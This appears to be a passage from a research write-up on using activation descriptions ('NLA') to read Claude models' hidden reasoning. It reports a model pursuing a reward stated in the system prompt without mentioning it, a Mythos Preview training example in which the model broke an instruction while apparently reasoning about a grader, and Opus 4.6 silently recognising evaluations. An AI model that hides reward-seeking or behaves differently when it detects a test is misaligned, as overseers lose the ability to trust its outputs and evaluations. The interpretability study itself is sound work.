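Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried this on a couplet that Opus 4.6 normally ends with "rabbit". When they changed the description's references from rabbits to mice, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time. The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit might simply have made that word more likely.

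A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the descriptions so that even numbers earned a penalty, and steered the model at a single token. It gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. The edit didn't include odd numbers as the answer, so later layers must have combined the new information with the task, much as they did when researchers swapped Texas for California. However, the original behaviour changes with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

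They ran the number experiment to study a pattern from a later audit. The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests, includes a training example in which the model broke an instruction. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was reasoning about how a grader would see its work, although its written output didn't mention a grader. The number experiment shows that information about rewards can drive an answer without appearing in the text. This makes that reading of the Mythos Preview example more plausible but doesn't test it, because the experiment used a different model and a much simpler task.

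NLA descriptions also suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised some tests without saying so. The descriptions mentioned being evaluated in more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations, while the model's own text passed that threshold on only one. In ordinary coding conversations, the descriptions mentioned it 4% of the time, and those conversations were about designing evaluations. To check the measure, the researchers rewrote prompts to be more realistic and steered the model towards or away from representing the situation as a test. Each time, the rate of mentions in the descriptions moved in the expected direction or didn't change.

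Those checks support the claim that the NLA detects something about evaluation in the activations, but not that it changes the model's conduct.
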